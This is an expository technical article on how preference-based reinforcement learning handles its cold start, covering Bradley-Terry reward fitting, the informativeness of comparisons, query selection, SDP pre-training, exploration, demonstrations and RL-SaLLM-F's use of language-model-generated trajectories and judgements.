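# Using language model outputs to initialise preference data for reward learning

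## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and why the first comparisons teach little

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Somebody has to specify how the reward is calculated, but many tasks, such as clearing a table or giving a helpful answer, have no obvious formula. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a judge instead looks at two pieces of behaviour at a time and says which is better, and a learning algorithm works out a reward that would explain the judge's answers. Language model developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

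Learning a reward from comparisons tends to start badly because an untrained program behaves so poorly that a choice between two pieces of its behaviour carries almost no information. This cold start lasts until enough useful judgements have come in. One remedy, which researchers have tried in robotics, language model training and recommendation, is to have a language model supply example behaviours, simulated choices, or guesses about what a user wants before the real comparisons begin. Whether that helps depends on what goes wrong at the start.

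### The loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the procedure its modern form. The system has two neural networks, a policy that picks an action based on the current observation and a reward model that assigns a number to each pair of observation and action.

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in its environment, producing trajectories (sequences of observations and actions), while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to score well on the reward model. In the second, the system cuts short clips from those trajectories and shows them to a judge in pairs; each pair is called a comparison, or query. In the third, supervised learning refits the reward model to all the judgements so far, which changes the policy's target. In the original experiments, the clips lasted one to two seconds,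 contractors took three to five seconds to answer, and the judgements covered less than 1% of the policy's experience. A judge could also call a tie, which the system recorded as half a win for each clip, or say that the pair couldn't be compared, in which case the system dropped it.

Many later systems store past experience in a replay buffer and draw their pairs from it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) rescored the whole buffer whenever the reward model changed, so that old experience stayed usable. In language model work, a trajectory is a prompt together with its answer, and the buffer is a pool of candidate answers. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) used ten answers to each prompt, which makes 45 possible pairs per prompt and 22,500 for a round of 500 prompts, more than anyone would pay to label.

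Most robotics experiments replace the human judge with a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the benchmark's true reward over each clip and picks the one with the higher total. Real people are less exact, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced scripted teachers with human-like faults. One answers noisily, another gives the end of a clip too much weight, and a third flips 10% of its answers. A fourth declares a tie when the totals are close, and a fifth skips the pair when both totals are low. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses this design, applying all five faults at once. Ties and skips matter most for the cold start, because an untrained policy mainly produces pairs whose totals are close or both low.

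### From choices to a reward

Take two clips of equal length, A and B, and add up the reward model's scores $\hat r$ over the states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$ of each:

$$R_A=\sum_t \hat r(s^A_t,a^A_t), \qquad R_B=\sum_t \hat r(s^B_t,a^B_t).$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, turns these totals into the probability that the judge prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

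Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{R_A}$ gives the second form, which depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives each player's estimated chance of winning.

To fit the model, let $y=1$ when the judge prefers A, $y=0$ when the judge prefers B, and $y=\tfrac12$ for a tie. The model gives a win for A the probability $P(A\succ B)$ and a win for B the probability $P(B\succ A)=1-P(A\succ B)$. Training should make the labels in the data as probable as possible. Taking logarithms, flipping the sign so that smaller is better, and averaging over the stored preference data $D$ gives the cross-entropy loss:

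$$L=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(A,B,y)\in D}\Big[\,y\log P(A\succ B)+(1-y)\log P(B\succ A)\Big].$$

For one pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to $R_A$ is $P(A\succ B)-y$. If the judge picked A and the model's predicted probability of that was 50%, the derivative is −0.5, so a gradient descent step raises A's total and lowers B's, as it should.

This check matters because published papers use different label conventions. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), a method for training four-legged robots, uses 1 for a win by the first clip, while *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a method for finding clearer pairs, uses 1 for a win by the second. Each paper's loss matches its convention. Two other papers contradict themselves. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines label 1 as a win for A, but its printed loss pairs that label with the probability that B wins, so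 anyone who implemented the loss as printed would learn a reversed reward. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines 1 as a win for the first clip, but uses it for a win by the second in both the loss and the scripted teacher. These are probably errors in the notation and not in the code, since a reversed reward would be unlikely to have trained robots to do their tasks.

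Comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward, because adding the same constant to the reward at every step does not change any prediction when the clips have equal length. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the zero point by requiring all scores to sum to zero, while Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned rewards to have mean zero.

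The formula also simplifies how people judge. It implies that mistakes vanish once the gap is large enough, but people still make some, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer on every query. People also don't simply add up what they see. *SP3O* (2026) gives the example of two robots at the same average distance from their goal, one moving towards it and the other moving away. An evaluator would prefer the robot that is approaching, although a reward that depends only on distance gives both clips about the same total.

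### What makes a query ambiguous

In the first rounds, the policy is random or close to it. Wang and colleagues describe early pairs as uniformly poor and lacking variation that matters to the task. Both faults cause query ambiguity, where two samples are so alike in quality that a judge cannot label them reliably, but they do harm in different ways.

Sometimes the samples are equally good or, more often, equally bad. Kadokawa and colleagues note that such behaviours may be easy to tell apart even when it is hard to say which is better. They tested this by showing each of five people 105 pairs of clips of a four-legged robot and asking which clip in each pair came closer to a reference video in body height and tilt. When both clips missed the reference by about the same amount, participants answered "can't decide" for around 60% of the pairs. Nobody gave that answer once the difference in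 error passed 0.4 on the paper's scale. When participants did choose a clip, they were right more than 80% of the time, whatever the difference in error. Five participants is a small group, but Mu and colleagues found the same pattern on three other simulated tasks, where labellers skipped fewer pairs and got fewer wrong as the gap in true reward grew.

Samples can also differ visibly in ways that have nothing to do with the task. Tu and colleagues show two failed attempts at pressing a button. In one, the robot arm drifts upward with large movements, and in the other it moves back and to the left with small ones. A scripted teacher still returns an answer because it compares true rewards, however close they are. A person or a language model has to pick some criterion, perhaps distance to the button or smoothness. The language model that Tu and colleagues used as a judge agreed with the scripted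 teacher only slightly more often than chance.

When two behaviours are equally good, the judge's labels are noisy. Over many comparisons the noise cancels out, and the labelling effort is wasted. If the behaviours differ in some irrelevant way, the labels can be biased instead. For example, if the judge habitually prefers the smoother motion, the reward model will learn to reward smoothness, and more labels of the same kind will only reinforce this.

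A tie between two visibly different clips, however, teaches the reward model that the visible difference does not matter. Christiano and colleagues noted that ties are still quite informative provided they are not too common. Discarding every undecided pair may therefore be a mistake.

### What one comparison is worth

In the simplest case, we can calculate how much a comparison teaches. Suppose each sample has a single measurable feature, say progress towards the button, and the reward is that feature times a weight $w$. The true weight is 1, and the learner has to estimate it. If two samples' features differ by $d$, the probability that the judge prefers the one with more progress is $p=1/(1+e^{-wd})$.

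The standard measure here is Fisher information: how strongly the label's probability responds to a small change in $w$, squared, and divided by the variance of the label. The response is $p(1-p)\,d$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the information in one comparison is

$$I = p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

Shen and colleagues give the same expression for rewards with many features. Information adds up over independent comparisons, and when there are many of them, the variance of the estimated weight is approximately one divided by the total information.

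| Feature gap $d$ | Chance that the better sample wins | Information | Comparisons needed to equal one at gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | about 168 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.42 | 1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | about 93 |

At a gap of 0.1, the label is almost random and the weight barely influences it. At a gap of 10, the weight matters a great deal in principle, but the label is almost certain and would be the same with a weight of 0.9 or 1.1. Shen and colleagues compare this second case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how strong either player is. The most informative gap in this example is about 2.4.

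The table only measures how well a comparison refines a weight that is already roughly right. At the cold start, a learner may not know whether the weight is positive or negative, and pairs with an obvious winner are excellent for finding out. If the weight is either +1 or −1, a single label at a gap of 10 identifies the sign with about one chance in 22,000 of error. At a gap of 0.1, a bound in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) implies that no method can reach 90% reliability with fewer than about 250 labels. Pairs with an obvious winner can therefore show a learner the direction of the reward, but they are nearly worthless after that. Very similar pairs provide little information in both situations. This matters for seeding because a competent trajectory from a language model, paired with one from a random policy, is an obvious winner.

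The formula also needs $p$, which depends on the weight the learner is trying to find. In practice, one uses the current estimate of the weight. If that estimate is zero, as it may well be at the start, the estimated $p$ is 1/2 for every pair, and the estimated information is $d^2/4$. For the pair with a gap of 10, this gives 25, but the true value is 0.0045.

Moreover, a real reward model has no single known feature. Shen and colleagues apply the calculation to the last layer of a neural network, and acknowledge that this works only if the layer's features are informative. Early in training, there is little reason to expect them to be.

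Finally, the example assumes that the judge notices the difference between the samples. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the samples are close from those that are hard because the difference is easy to miss, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Xing models this with an attention factor $\beta$ that multiplies the reward gap before the judge responds to it. With $\beta=0.1$, the pair with a gap of 2 carries about 0.0099 units of information, compared with 0.42 under full attention, and its labels look just like those of a pair that really is close. Xing also found slightly more circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) in 15,001 human votes between language models than chance would produce. Uneven attention could cause this, but so could pooling votes from people with different tastes, and the votes departed only slightly from what a single score would predict.

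### Choosing pairs, and where choice runs out

Since labels cost money and pairs differ so much in value, most systems try to select the most useful pairs to label. The usual method is ensemble disagreement. The system trains several reward models on the same data, in Christiano and colleagues' version each on its own random resample, and uses each model to predict the winner of many candidate pairs. It then sends the judge the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Suppose three models give A a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of winning in one pair, and all give it 50% in another. The average is 50% for both pairs, but only the first has conflicting predictions that a label could help resolve.

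Lee and colleagues compared this in their B-Pref experiments with several alternatives:

- uniform sampling, which picks pairs at random;
- entropy sampling, which takes the pairs that a single model puts closest to 50%;
- coverage sampling, which spreads the queries over as many different states as possible;
- hybrids, which filter by uncertainty and then spread out what remains.

On a task with a simulated four-legged walker, choosing pairs by disagreement or entropy worked best, even though the scripted teacher declared more of those pairs to be ties. Choosing by coverage worked no better than choosing at random. Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage of disagreement and entropy to uncertain pairs giving the reward model more information, which fits the point above about ties between visibly different clips.

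Selecting queries by disagreement has had mixed results elsewhere. Christiano and colleagues called disagreement "a crude approximation" to the true value of a query and found that selecting by it hurt performance on some tasks. In the CLARIFY experiments, Mu and colleagues measured the share of queries that had a clear winner, as judged by a scripted teacher that skips close calls. On a hammering task, this share was 12.67% for a method that selects by disagreement and 50.33% for a plain baseline. The disagreement method still produced the better policy, with about 15% success against almost none, so the share of clear pairs doesn't fully measure how good a selection is. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) therefore try to balance how informative a query is against how easily a judge can tell the two clips apart. For language models, Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules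 on three models and two datasets. The most accurate and stable rules were those that maximise the Fisher information of a whole batch, which favours varied pairs with moderate gaps in reward.

Those answers, however, came from language models that could already write. All of these rules choose among existing pairs, so the best query they can find is limited by what the buffer contains. Suppose that, in the example, no two samples in the buffer differ by more than 0.1 in progress. The best possible query then carries 0.0025 units of information, and a thousand such queries carry about as much as six at a gap of 2. The reward models may assign very different values to a pressed button, but if no clip shows one, no query can test those values. Kadokawa and colleagues make the same objection to methods that select from a fixed dataset, which assume that the dataset already contains good, easily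 comparable pairs.

The training loop makes this worse. Weak labels produce a weak reward model, which trains a weak policy, which fills the buffer with more trajectories like the earlier ones. New kinds of samples are needed to break this cycle. Kadokawa and colleagues train a new policy from scratch after each reward update and compare it with earlier ones, while PEBBLE has the policy look for novel states before the first query. A language model is another source, since it can write a plausible successful trajectory unlike any the policy has produced.

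A generated sample has no preference label, so someone has to decide how to add it to the data. Tu and colleagues immediately label it the winner of its pair. Wang and colleagues use it only as an anchor, a reference point for comparison, and let a judge assign the label. The loss gives an assumed label the same weight as a judge's label, so a wrong assumption affects the learned reward as much as a wrong judgement would. We therefore need to establish what can be assumed about a generated sample before anyone has judged it.

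## Starting from data assumed to be poor

The easiest assumption to make about an unjudged sample is that it is bad. An untrained policy can produce any number of bad samples without a language model. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) based a method called Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP) on this assumption. Before the first comparison, they train the reward model to give the lowest possible reward to everything a random policy does. Language model outputs have to work better than SDP and a few other ways of starting without a language model.

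### How SDP works

Muslimani and Taylor count a trajectory as sub-optimal if every step in it earns close to the minimum reward, so that for some small $\epsilon$

$$r(s_t,a_t)-r_{\min}<\epsilon \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

Nobody can check this condition in practice, because doing so requires the true reward, which the learner lacks. The main experiments therefore use 50,000 steps collected from a policy that acts at random, on the assumption that the condition holds.

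The first phase trains the reward model. Every one of the $N$ collected steps gets the label $r_{\min}$, which is 0 in these benchmarks, and regression then minimises the average squared error:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat r(s_i,a_i)-r_{\min}\big)^2.$$

This loss gives each step its own target, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss. After training, the network predicts rewards near zero for the states that a random policy tends to visit, instead of the arbitrary values produced by its random initial weights.

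The second phase trains the policy. The same 50,000 random steps go into the replay buffer with their zero labels, and the policy acts and learns for as many steps as normally pass between two rounds of feedback (20,000 on the locomotion tasks). The pre-trained reward model scores each new step, which enters both the replay buffer and a separate pool that supplies the queries. The random steps never enter that pool, so the judge's first comparisons show only new behaviour.

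Since all the labels are the same, they contain no information about which of two poor clips is better. Any benefit has to come from the reward model's changed starting point and the new behaviour in the second phase. Both seem to matter, because leaving out either phase made results worse on a running task with comparisons and on a walking task where the teacher gave numerical ratings. Just adding zero-labelled data to the replay buffer, a technique from offline reinforcement learning, produced an average score of 104 on the walking task, about a quarter of what full SDP achieved.

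Setting all of a network's weights to zero is a trivial way to make it output zero, but Muslimani and Taylor got much worse results with this than with pre-training. Pre-training on random numbers instead of real steps was also worse, so the network apparently has to learn the low value on states the robot actually visits.

### What it gained

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to PEBBLE and to three later methods built on it (RUNE, SURF and MRN). They tested it on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies walk, run or balance, and five from Meta-World, which uses a simulated robot arm. A scripted teacher answered the same number of comparisons with and without SDP, and each result is an average over five runs. The table gives final performance for PEBBLE, as a score out of 1,000 for the first four tasks and a success rate for the others.

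| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 226 | 534 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 350 | 753 |
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |
| Door-unlock | 500 | 42% | 80% |
| Door-lock | 500 | 38% | 80% |
| Drawer-open | 1,000 | 4% | 36% |
| Window-open | 200 | 34% | 54% |

Across the four methods and nine tasks, SDP significantly improved final performance or the area under the learning curve in 23 of 36 cases. It never made either significantly worse, although average final performance fell in three cases, including RUNE on Door-lock, where the success rate went from 62% to 40%. Muslimani and Taylor report no correction for multiple tests, but chance alone would produce significant improvements in only about two to four cases. The printed p-values for RUNE and SURF on Door-unlock appear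 to be swapped, which doesn't affect the total.

The baselines also received the 50,000 random steps, for use by both the policy and the reward model, so extra experience doesn't explain the gain. However, the only obvious way to use unlabelled steps for a baseline's reward model is to draw queries from them. If the baselines did this, they used some of their comparisons on pairs of random clips, which are among the most ambiguous queries. Part of SDP's advantage may then come from not asking the judge to compare those clips.

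The low-quality data need not come from the target task. In three experiments, Muslimani and Taylor took it from partly trained policies for a different task with the same robot, such as standing for a robot that had to walk. These policies scored about 15–20% of what a fully trained one would. SDP did about as well with this data as with data from the target task.

Sixteen people, most with a background in AI, also took part in a study. Seven gave 40 preferences per method on a task where a pendulum has to swing up and balance, and twelve gave 48 on the cartpole version (three people did both). SDP significantly beat PEBBLE on both tasks, in final performance or area under the curve. The instructions probably made the early queries easier, because participants were told to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher if both clips were bad. People judging two failed attempts usually lack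 such a criterion.

### When "poor" data contains good steps

How badly a random policy performs depends on the task. Muslimani and Taylor checked the true rewards of random steps on three tasks where the maximum is 1. On Cheetah-run, no step earned more than 0.007, so SDP's label of zero was nearly exact. Steps on Walker-walk reached 0.29, and on Quadruped-walk the rewards ranged from 0 to almost 1, so SDP gave some nearly optimal steps a label of zero. SDP still more than doubled PEBBLE's score on Quadruped-walk, so the method can tolerate some wrong labels.

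It can do so because the error can be corrected both in the reward model and in the replay buffer. Suppose a random trajectory includes some steps worth 0.8 each, and pre-training has pushed their predicted reward to 0. Later, a query shows a new clip with similar steps next to a clip of the robot lying on its back. The reward model gives both clips a total of about 0, but the judge prefers the first, and the next training step raises its total. The regression loss doesn't pull that total back down, because it applies only during pre-training. In the replay buffer, the zero labels are replaced when PEBBLE rescores the stored steps, which its successors also do. When Muslimani and Taylor froze those labels at zero on Walker-walk, performance suffered.

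This correction is indirect, however, because the mislabelled steps are not in the query pool. The reward model can only learn their value from similar steps in newer clips, and a policy that has learned to avoid such states may rarely produce those clips. With enough wrong labels, the method fails, as Muslimani and Taylor found when they tried SDP on Cheetah-run with data from a fully trained policy, labelled zero as usual. SDP would therefore be a bad way to use competent trajectories written by a language model.

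### A flat initial reward

It is unclear how much SDP's success depends on knowing that its data is poor. Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, started from a different problem. The random weights of an untrained reward network produce a reward that is high in some places and low in others. In a small gridworld where an agent has to walk to the opposite corner, runs went much better when the initial reward happened to point towards the goal.

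To fix this, they let the agent explore for 15 episodes, then fit the network once so that every visited state had the same reward, 0.4. Over three runs on a 7×7 grid, this gave better returns than the standard initialisations. Results also varied less between runs than with any standard initialisation except all-zero weights, which performed poorly. The method also beat a standard initialisation on a 15×15 grid. These problems are tiny, and the method was tested in very few runs.

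Still, the procedure is nearly the same as SDP's first phase, since the choice between 0.4 and 0 makes no difference when the clips have equal length. Some of SDP's gain might therefore come from removing the random bumps in the initial reward, whatever the quality of the data. Muslimani and Taylor did not compare SDP with this simpler initialisation, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

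### Exploring before the first query

PEBBLE's own answer to the cold start makes no assumption about quality at all. Before the first query, the policy trains for 10,000 steps on a reward for visiting unfamiliar states. The quantity it tries to increase is the state entropy,

$$\mathcal H(s)=-\mathbb E\big[\log p(s)\big],$$

where $p(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$. Entropy is high when visits are spread evenly over many states. Since $p(s)$ is hard to calculate for a robot, Lee and colleagues use a substitute. They find the $k$-th nearest neighbour $s_t^k$ of the current state among all the states in the replay buffer, and pay a bonus that grows with the distance to it:

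$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^k\rVert.$$

A state at distance 1 from that neighbour gets a bonus of 0, and one at distance 0.1, in a region the policy has already covered well, gets about −2.3. The implementation also divides the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation. On Quadruped-walk with 1,400 queries, rescoring the buffer gave a large gain, and adding this phase further improved learning speed and the final score. This phase also helped a version of Christiano and colleagues' method on two of three locomotion tasks.

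PEBBLE does not train the reward model during this phase. *RIME* (2024), a later method for noisy preferences, trains it to predict the exploration bonus, so RIME's reward model starts out rewarding novelty, while SDP's starts from labels of zero. The SDP experiments kept PEBBLE's exploration and added to it, and on most tasks they also labelled the exploratory steps as poor. The table therefore shows gains over a baseline that already explores.

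Exploration is still used even when a model, rather than a person, judges the behaviour. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, rank three to five images of a robot arm at a time. Their system spends the first 18 of its 200 training rounds on PEBBLE-style exploration, without any queries. Each round adds only one trajectory, so without this warm-up the first query would have to compare images from about one attempt. Katkuri and colleagues acknowledge that undirected behaviour is a problem for real robots, where they hope the method will eventually be used, and suggest trying a shorter warm-up. Every preference method they compared used the same warm-up, so the study doesn't measure how much it contributed.

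### Starting from demonstrations

Random and exploratory data rarely shows the task done well. A person can provide that by demonstrating it, although Lee and colleagues chose exploration partly because demonstrations are hard to obtain. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations to narrow down the reward before asking any questions. They assume that the reward of a trajectory $\xi$ is $w\cdot\Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists a few known features, such as average distance to the goal, and $w$ holds the unknown weights. After $n$ demonstrations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$, the probability of each possible $w$ is

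$$P(w\mid \xi_1,\dots,\xi_n)\propto \exp\Big(\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n} w\cdot\Phi(\xi_i)\Big).$$

Weights that give the demonstrations a high reward become more probable. The constant $\beta$ sets how far to trust the demonstrator, and at $\beta=0$ the demonstrations have no effect. Preference queries then refine the distribution over weights.

With simulated users, one demonstration and 10 queries gave as accurate an estimate of $w$ as 30 queries alone on a driving task, 35 on a lunar landing task and 20 on a reaching task. These are large reductions in queries, but the problems had only three or four features and no neural network to train. On the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, three demonstrations did worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that several poor demonstrations make the system more confident in the wrong weights.

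In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) argue that collecting demonstrations before queries is at least as informative as collecting them after. A demonstration is equally informative at any time, they reason, while the system can choose better queries when it already has some information. Their proof is convincing for a single query but less so for a series, because the system picks each query greedily, and the best next query need not begin the best series. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 queries, putting the demonstration first had a small but consistent advantage.

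Palan and colleagues also ran a study in which 15 people trained a real robot arm. Participants preferred the robot that learned from one demonstration and 15 queries to one that learned from five demonstrations alone. No group used queries alone, so the study supports adding queries to demonstrations but gives little evidence about adding demonstrations to queries.

The demonstration can also stay in use after the start. In Palan and colleagues' Iterated Correction variant, each query shows the demonstration alongside two new trajectories, and the one the person likes best takes the demonstration's place in the next query. This ensures that every query contains at least one reasonable option. Wang and colleagues later used generated trajectories for the same purpose. Iterated Correction helped most when the demonstration was bad. On the driving task, 10 queries with it achieved as much as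 far more than 25 without it when the demonstration was poor, and as much as about 20 when the demonstration was good.

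## Assuming the generated trajectory is the better one: RL-SaLLM-F

SDP gives a reward model only examples of failure, and human demonstrations of success are expensive to collect. A language model can write a successful trajectory for about a cent or less. In RL-SaLLM-F (Reinforcement Learning from Self-augmented LLM Feedback), Tu and colleagues used a language model to compare clips in place of a human judge and to write new clips. They added the new clips to the preference data as winners without anyone judging them.

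This happens throughout training rather than before it, so RL-SaLLM-F is not strictly an initialisation method. But the first generated trajectories arrive with the first queries, when the reward model has learned nothing, and a designer has to make the same choice about what to assume about them.

### One round of queries

The method builds on PEBBLE and keeps its exploration phase. After this phase, it draws pairs of clips from the replay buffer in batches of 20, up to 2,000 pairs per run. A program converts each ten-step clip to text, listing the gripper and object coordinates at every step and the target coordinates once. The method then asks the language model whether the two clips differ in achieving the goal and which one does better, with 0 as the answer if it is unsure.

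The system queries the language model again with the clips in the opposite order. If both answers pick the same clip, the system adds the pair to the preference data with that label, and otherwise it discards the pair. Tu and colleagues also tried storing the inconsistent pairs as ties, but this made the reward model worse. A tie from an attentive judge can be informative, as Christiano and colleagues noted, but two inconsistent answers may only mean that the language model guessed.

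A further prompt asks for a better trajectory that starts from the same state as the preferred clip, moves smoothly, reaches the object quickly and then brings it to the target. A program checks the length and format of the result, but nothing checks its quality. The system pairs the generated trajectory with the preferred clip and stores the generated one as the winner. Tu and colleagues call these trajectories "imagined" because no real or simulated robot performs them.

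The method only requires an imagined trajectory to be better than one particular clip, and early in training that clip usually shows a failure. This is a weaker assumption than the one Wang and colleagues describe, which is that generated trajectories are optimal.

Tu and colleagues give an example from Button Press, where the gripper starts about half a unit from the button. They prompted the language model for smooth motion that obeys the laws of physics, but the gripper hardly moves in the first five states of the imagined trajectory. It then covers half a unit in a single step, more than 400 times as far as in any earlier step, and pushes the button almost exactly to its target in the remaining states.

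### How reliable the judge was

Before building the full method, Tu and colleagues ran PEBBLE on Button Press with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in place of the scripted teacher. Its labels agreed with the scripted teacher's 58.2% of the time, and the policy stayed poor throughout. The swap check raised agreement to 64.8% and improved the policy, but it still failed at the task. Adding imagined trajectories raised agreement to 72.3%.

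That last gain did not come from a better judge, because the model and the labelling prompt stayed the same. Tu and colleagues measured agreement on pairs from the buffer, and a policy that learns faster fills the buffer with clips that are easier to tell apart. They found the same pattern on three more tasks, although the gain on Handle Pull was small:

| Task | Full method | Without swap check | Without imagined pairs | Imagined pairs only | Pairs discarded by full method |
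|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 72.3% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Door Open | 65.2% | 60.1% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 37.9% |
| Door Unlock | 71.7% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 59.6% | 34.1% |
| Handle Pull | 67.7% | 61.1% | 65.9% | 57.7% | 37.4% |

All columns but the last show agreement with the scripted teacher. In the "imagined pairs only" runs, Tu and colleagues still had the language model label buffer pairs to measure its accuracy, but they did not train the reward model on those labels.

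The discard rates give a rough idea of how often the judge was guessing. Suppose it labels a share $e$ of the pairs correctly every time and guesses at random on the rest. A single answer is then right with probability $e+(1-e)/2$. On Button Press, single answers were right 63.1% of the time, which makes $e$ about 26%. Two random guesses disagree half the time, so the swap check should discard half of the other 74%, or 37% of all pairs, and the remaining labels should be 71% accurate. The measured values were 36.7% and 72.3%. On the other three tasks, the same calculation comes within three percentage points of the measured values.

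If this is right, between half and two-thirds of the surviving labels were guesses that happened to match. The fit doesn't prove this, because a judge that sometimes favours whichever clip comes first and sometimes applies a consistent but irrelevant criterion could produce the same numbers. But guessing is also consistent with the results on Drawer Open, where GPT-4o-mini called only 0.8% of pairs equal and the larger GPT-4o called 28.5% equal.

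The swap check cannot detect a consistent mistake, and the printed example may contain one. In one clip, the gripper stays within 0.39 units of the button but drifts away from it. In the other, it stays about 0.5 units away and moves closer by less than 0.02. The language model chose the approaching clip in both orders, so the pair passed. This choice is defensible, but a reward based on distance to the button would be higher for the other clip.

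Stronger models judge trajectories better. On Drawer Open, GPT-4o agreed with the scripted teacher 80.1% of the time, compared with 73.9% for GPT-4o-mini, at about 20 times the price per query. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) reports a larger contrast in a simple grid world, where the better trajectory is the one that spends more steps on a goal square. Open Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did badly, mainly because they miscounted. GPT-4.1, which could write and run a short program to count the steps, labelled all 100 test pairs correctly. Few robot tasks reduce to counting, so this is weak evidence about how well models can compare two ambiguous failed attempts to press a button. But it suggests that some errors in the table came from poor arithmetic on lists of coordinates, which newer models could avoid.

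### What the imagined trajectories added

The main experiment covered eight tasks from MetaWorld, the robot-arm benchmark also used for SDP, with five random seeds per task and 500,000 steps of experience per run. Querying the language model cost about $2 per run. Overall, RL-SaLLM-F did about as well as PEBBLE with a scripted teacher, although it learned more slowly on some tasks. On Button Press and Drawer Open, it matched a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that received the true reward at every step. Tu and colleagues list success rates for six of the tasks, ranging from 57% on Handle Pull to 90% on Door Open.

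In ablations on four tasks, success rates were notably poor without the imagined pairs. When the method used only imagined pairs, the policy often improved quickly at first but became unstable later. Both kinds of pair were therefore necessary, at least with this judge.

Tu and colleagues also tested the reward model on a public dataset of clips from an agent that succeeded about half the time. Averaged over three tasks, the reward model trained with imagined pairs labelled 74.5% of pairs of these clips correctly, compared with 66.9% for one trained without them. This is better evidence than the agreement figures in the table, because both reward models were tested on the same pairs.

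The method looks less impressive on one Button Press trajectory, in which the arm presses the button and then drifts off, so the button springs back. PEBBLE's reward model followed the true reward most closely. The model trained only on imagined pairs had an unexpected peak at step 146, and the one trained without them kept the reward high for about 15 steps when it should have fallen. Tu and colleagues suggest that the language model handled fine detail too poorly, which distorted the trajectories it wrote and led to wrong labels. The full method avoided both errors. It still matched the true reward less closely than PEBBLE did, yet it had a higher success rate. Tu and colleagues suspect that this is because the benchmark's reward is an imperfect guide to success, or because the extra pairs made training more stable.

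The imagined trajectories often worked less well when Tu and colleagues generated them with a Decision Transformer, a sequence model they had trained on 30 expert trajectories, instead of the language model. They attribute this to states unlike those in its small training set.

### Whether physics matters

Tu and colleagues argue that an imagined trajectory in which the arm teleports is harmless here, because the system uses imagined trajectories only in comparisons and the reward depends only on the current state.

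The Bradley-Terry formula supports them up to a point. Call the imagined trajectory $G$ and the real clip $A$. They share their first state, so its reward cancels, and the predicted probability depends only on

$$R_G-R_A=\sum_{t=2}^{10}\big[\hat r(s^G_t)-\hat r(s^A_t)\big].$$

This sum does not depend on how the arm got from one state to the next. Shuffling the ten states of $G$ would leave it unchanged, so an impossible jump between two possible states does no harm and may even help. A real arm could not have crossed half a unit and pressed the button in ten steps, so breaking the laws of physics makes the imagined trajectory more likely to be the better one.

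The argument doesn't cover individual states that are physically impossible. In the last five states of the printed example, the gripper and the button have identical coordinates, although both are solid objects. The reward model learns a high value for those states, and whether that value carries over to a gripper touching the button from outside depends on how the network generalises. The argument also doesn't work for rewards that depend on actions, because the imagined trajectories contain no actions, so a reward model cannot learn from them to penalise wasted effort or jerky control.

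It also applies only to comparisons. *ImagineBench* (2025) tested existing algorithms that train a policy on stored trajectories, using trajectories written by a language model. On hard tasks, the policies succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 64% for policies trained on real trajectories. These algorithms learn from the data what state each action leads to, so false transitions could partly explain the gap.

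### When the imagined trajectory is not better

The rule fails most simply when the language model writes a trajectory that is worse than the clip it was supposed to beat. Tu and colleagues scored the imagined trajectories with the true reward on four tasks. On average, the imagined trajectories scored higher than the clips the language model had preferred, and at least as high as the clips a scripted teacher would have preferred. They were best on the tasks where the method did best. But the rule assumes that the imagined trajectory is better in each pair, and a few excellent trajectories could raise the average even if many others lost. Tu and colleagues do not report how often the imagined trajectory won.

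Because the assumed label always favours the imagined trajectory, its errors do not cancel out as a guessing judge's errors do. Only the judged pairs can counteract them.

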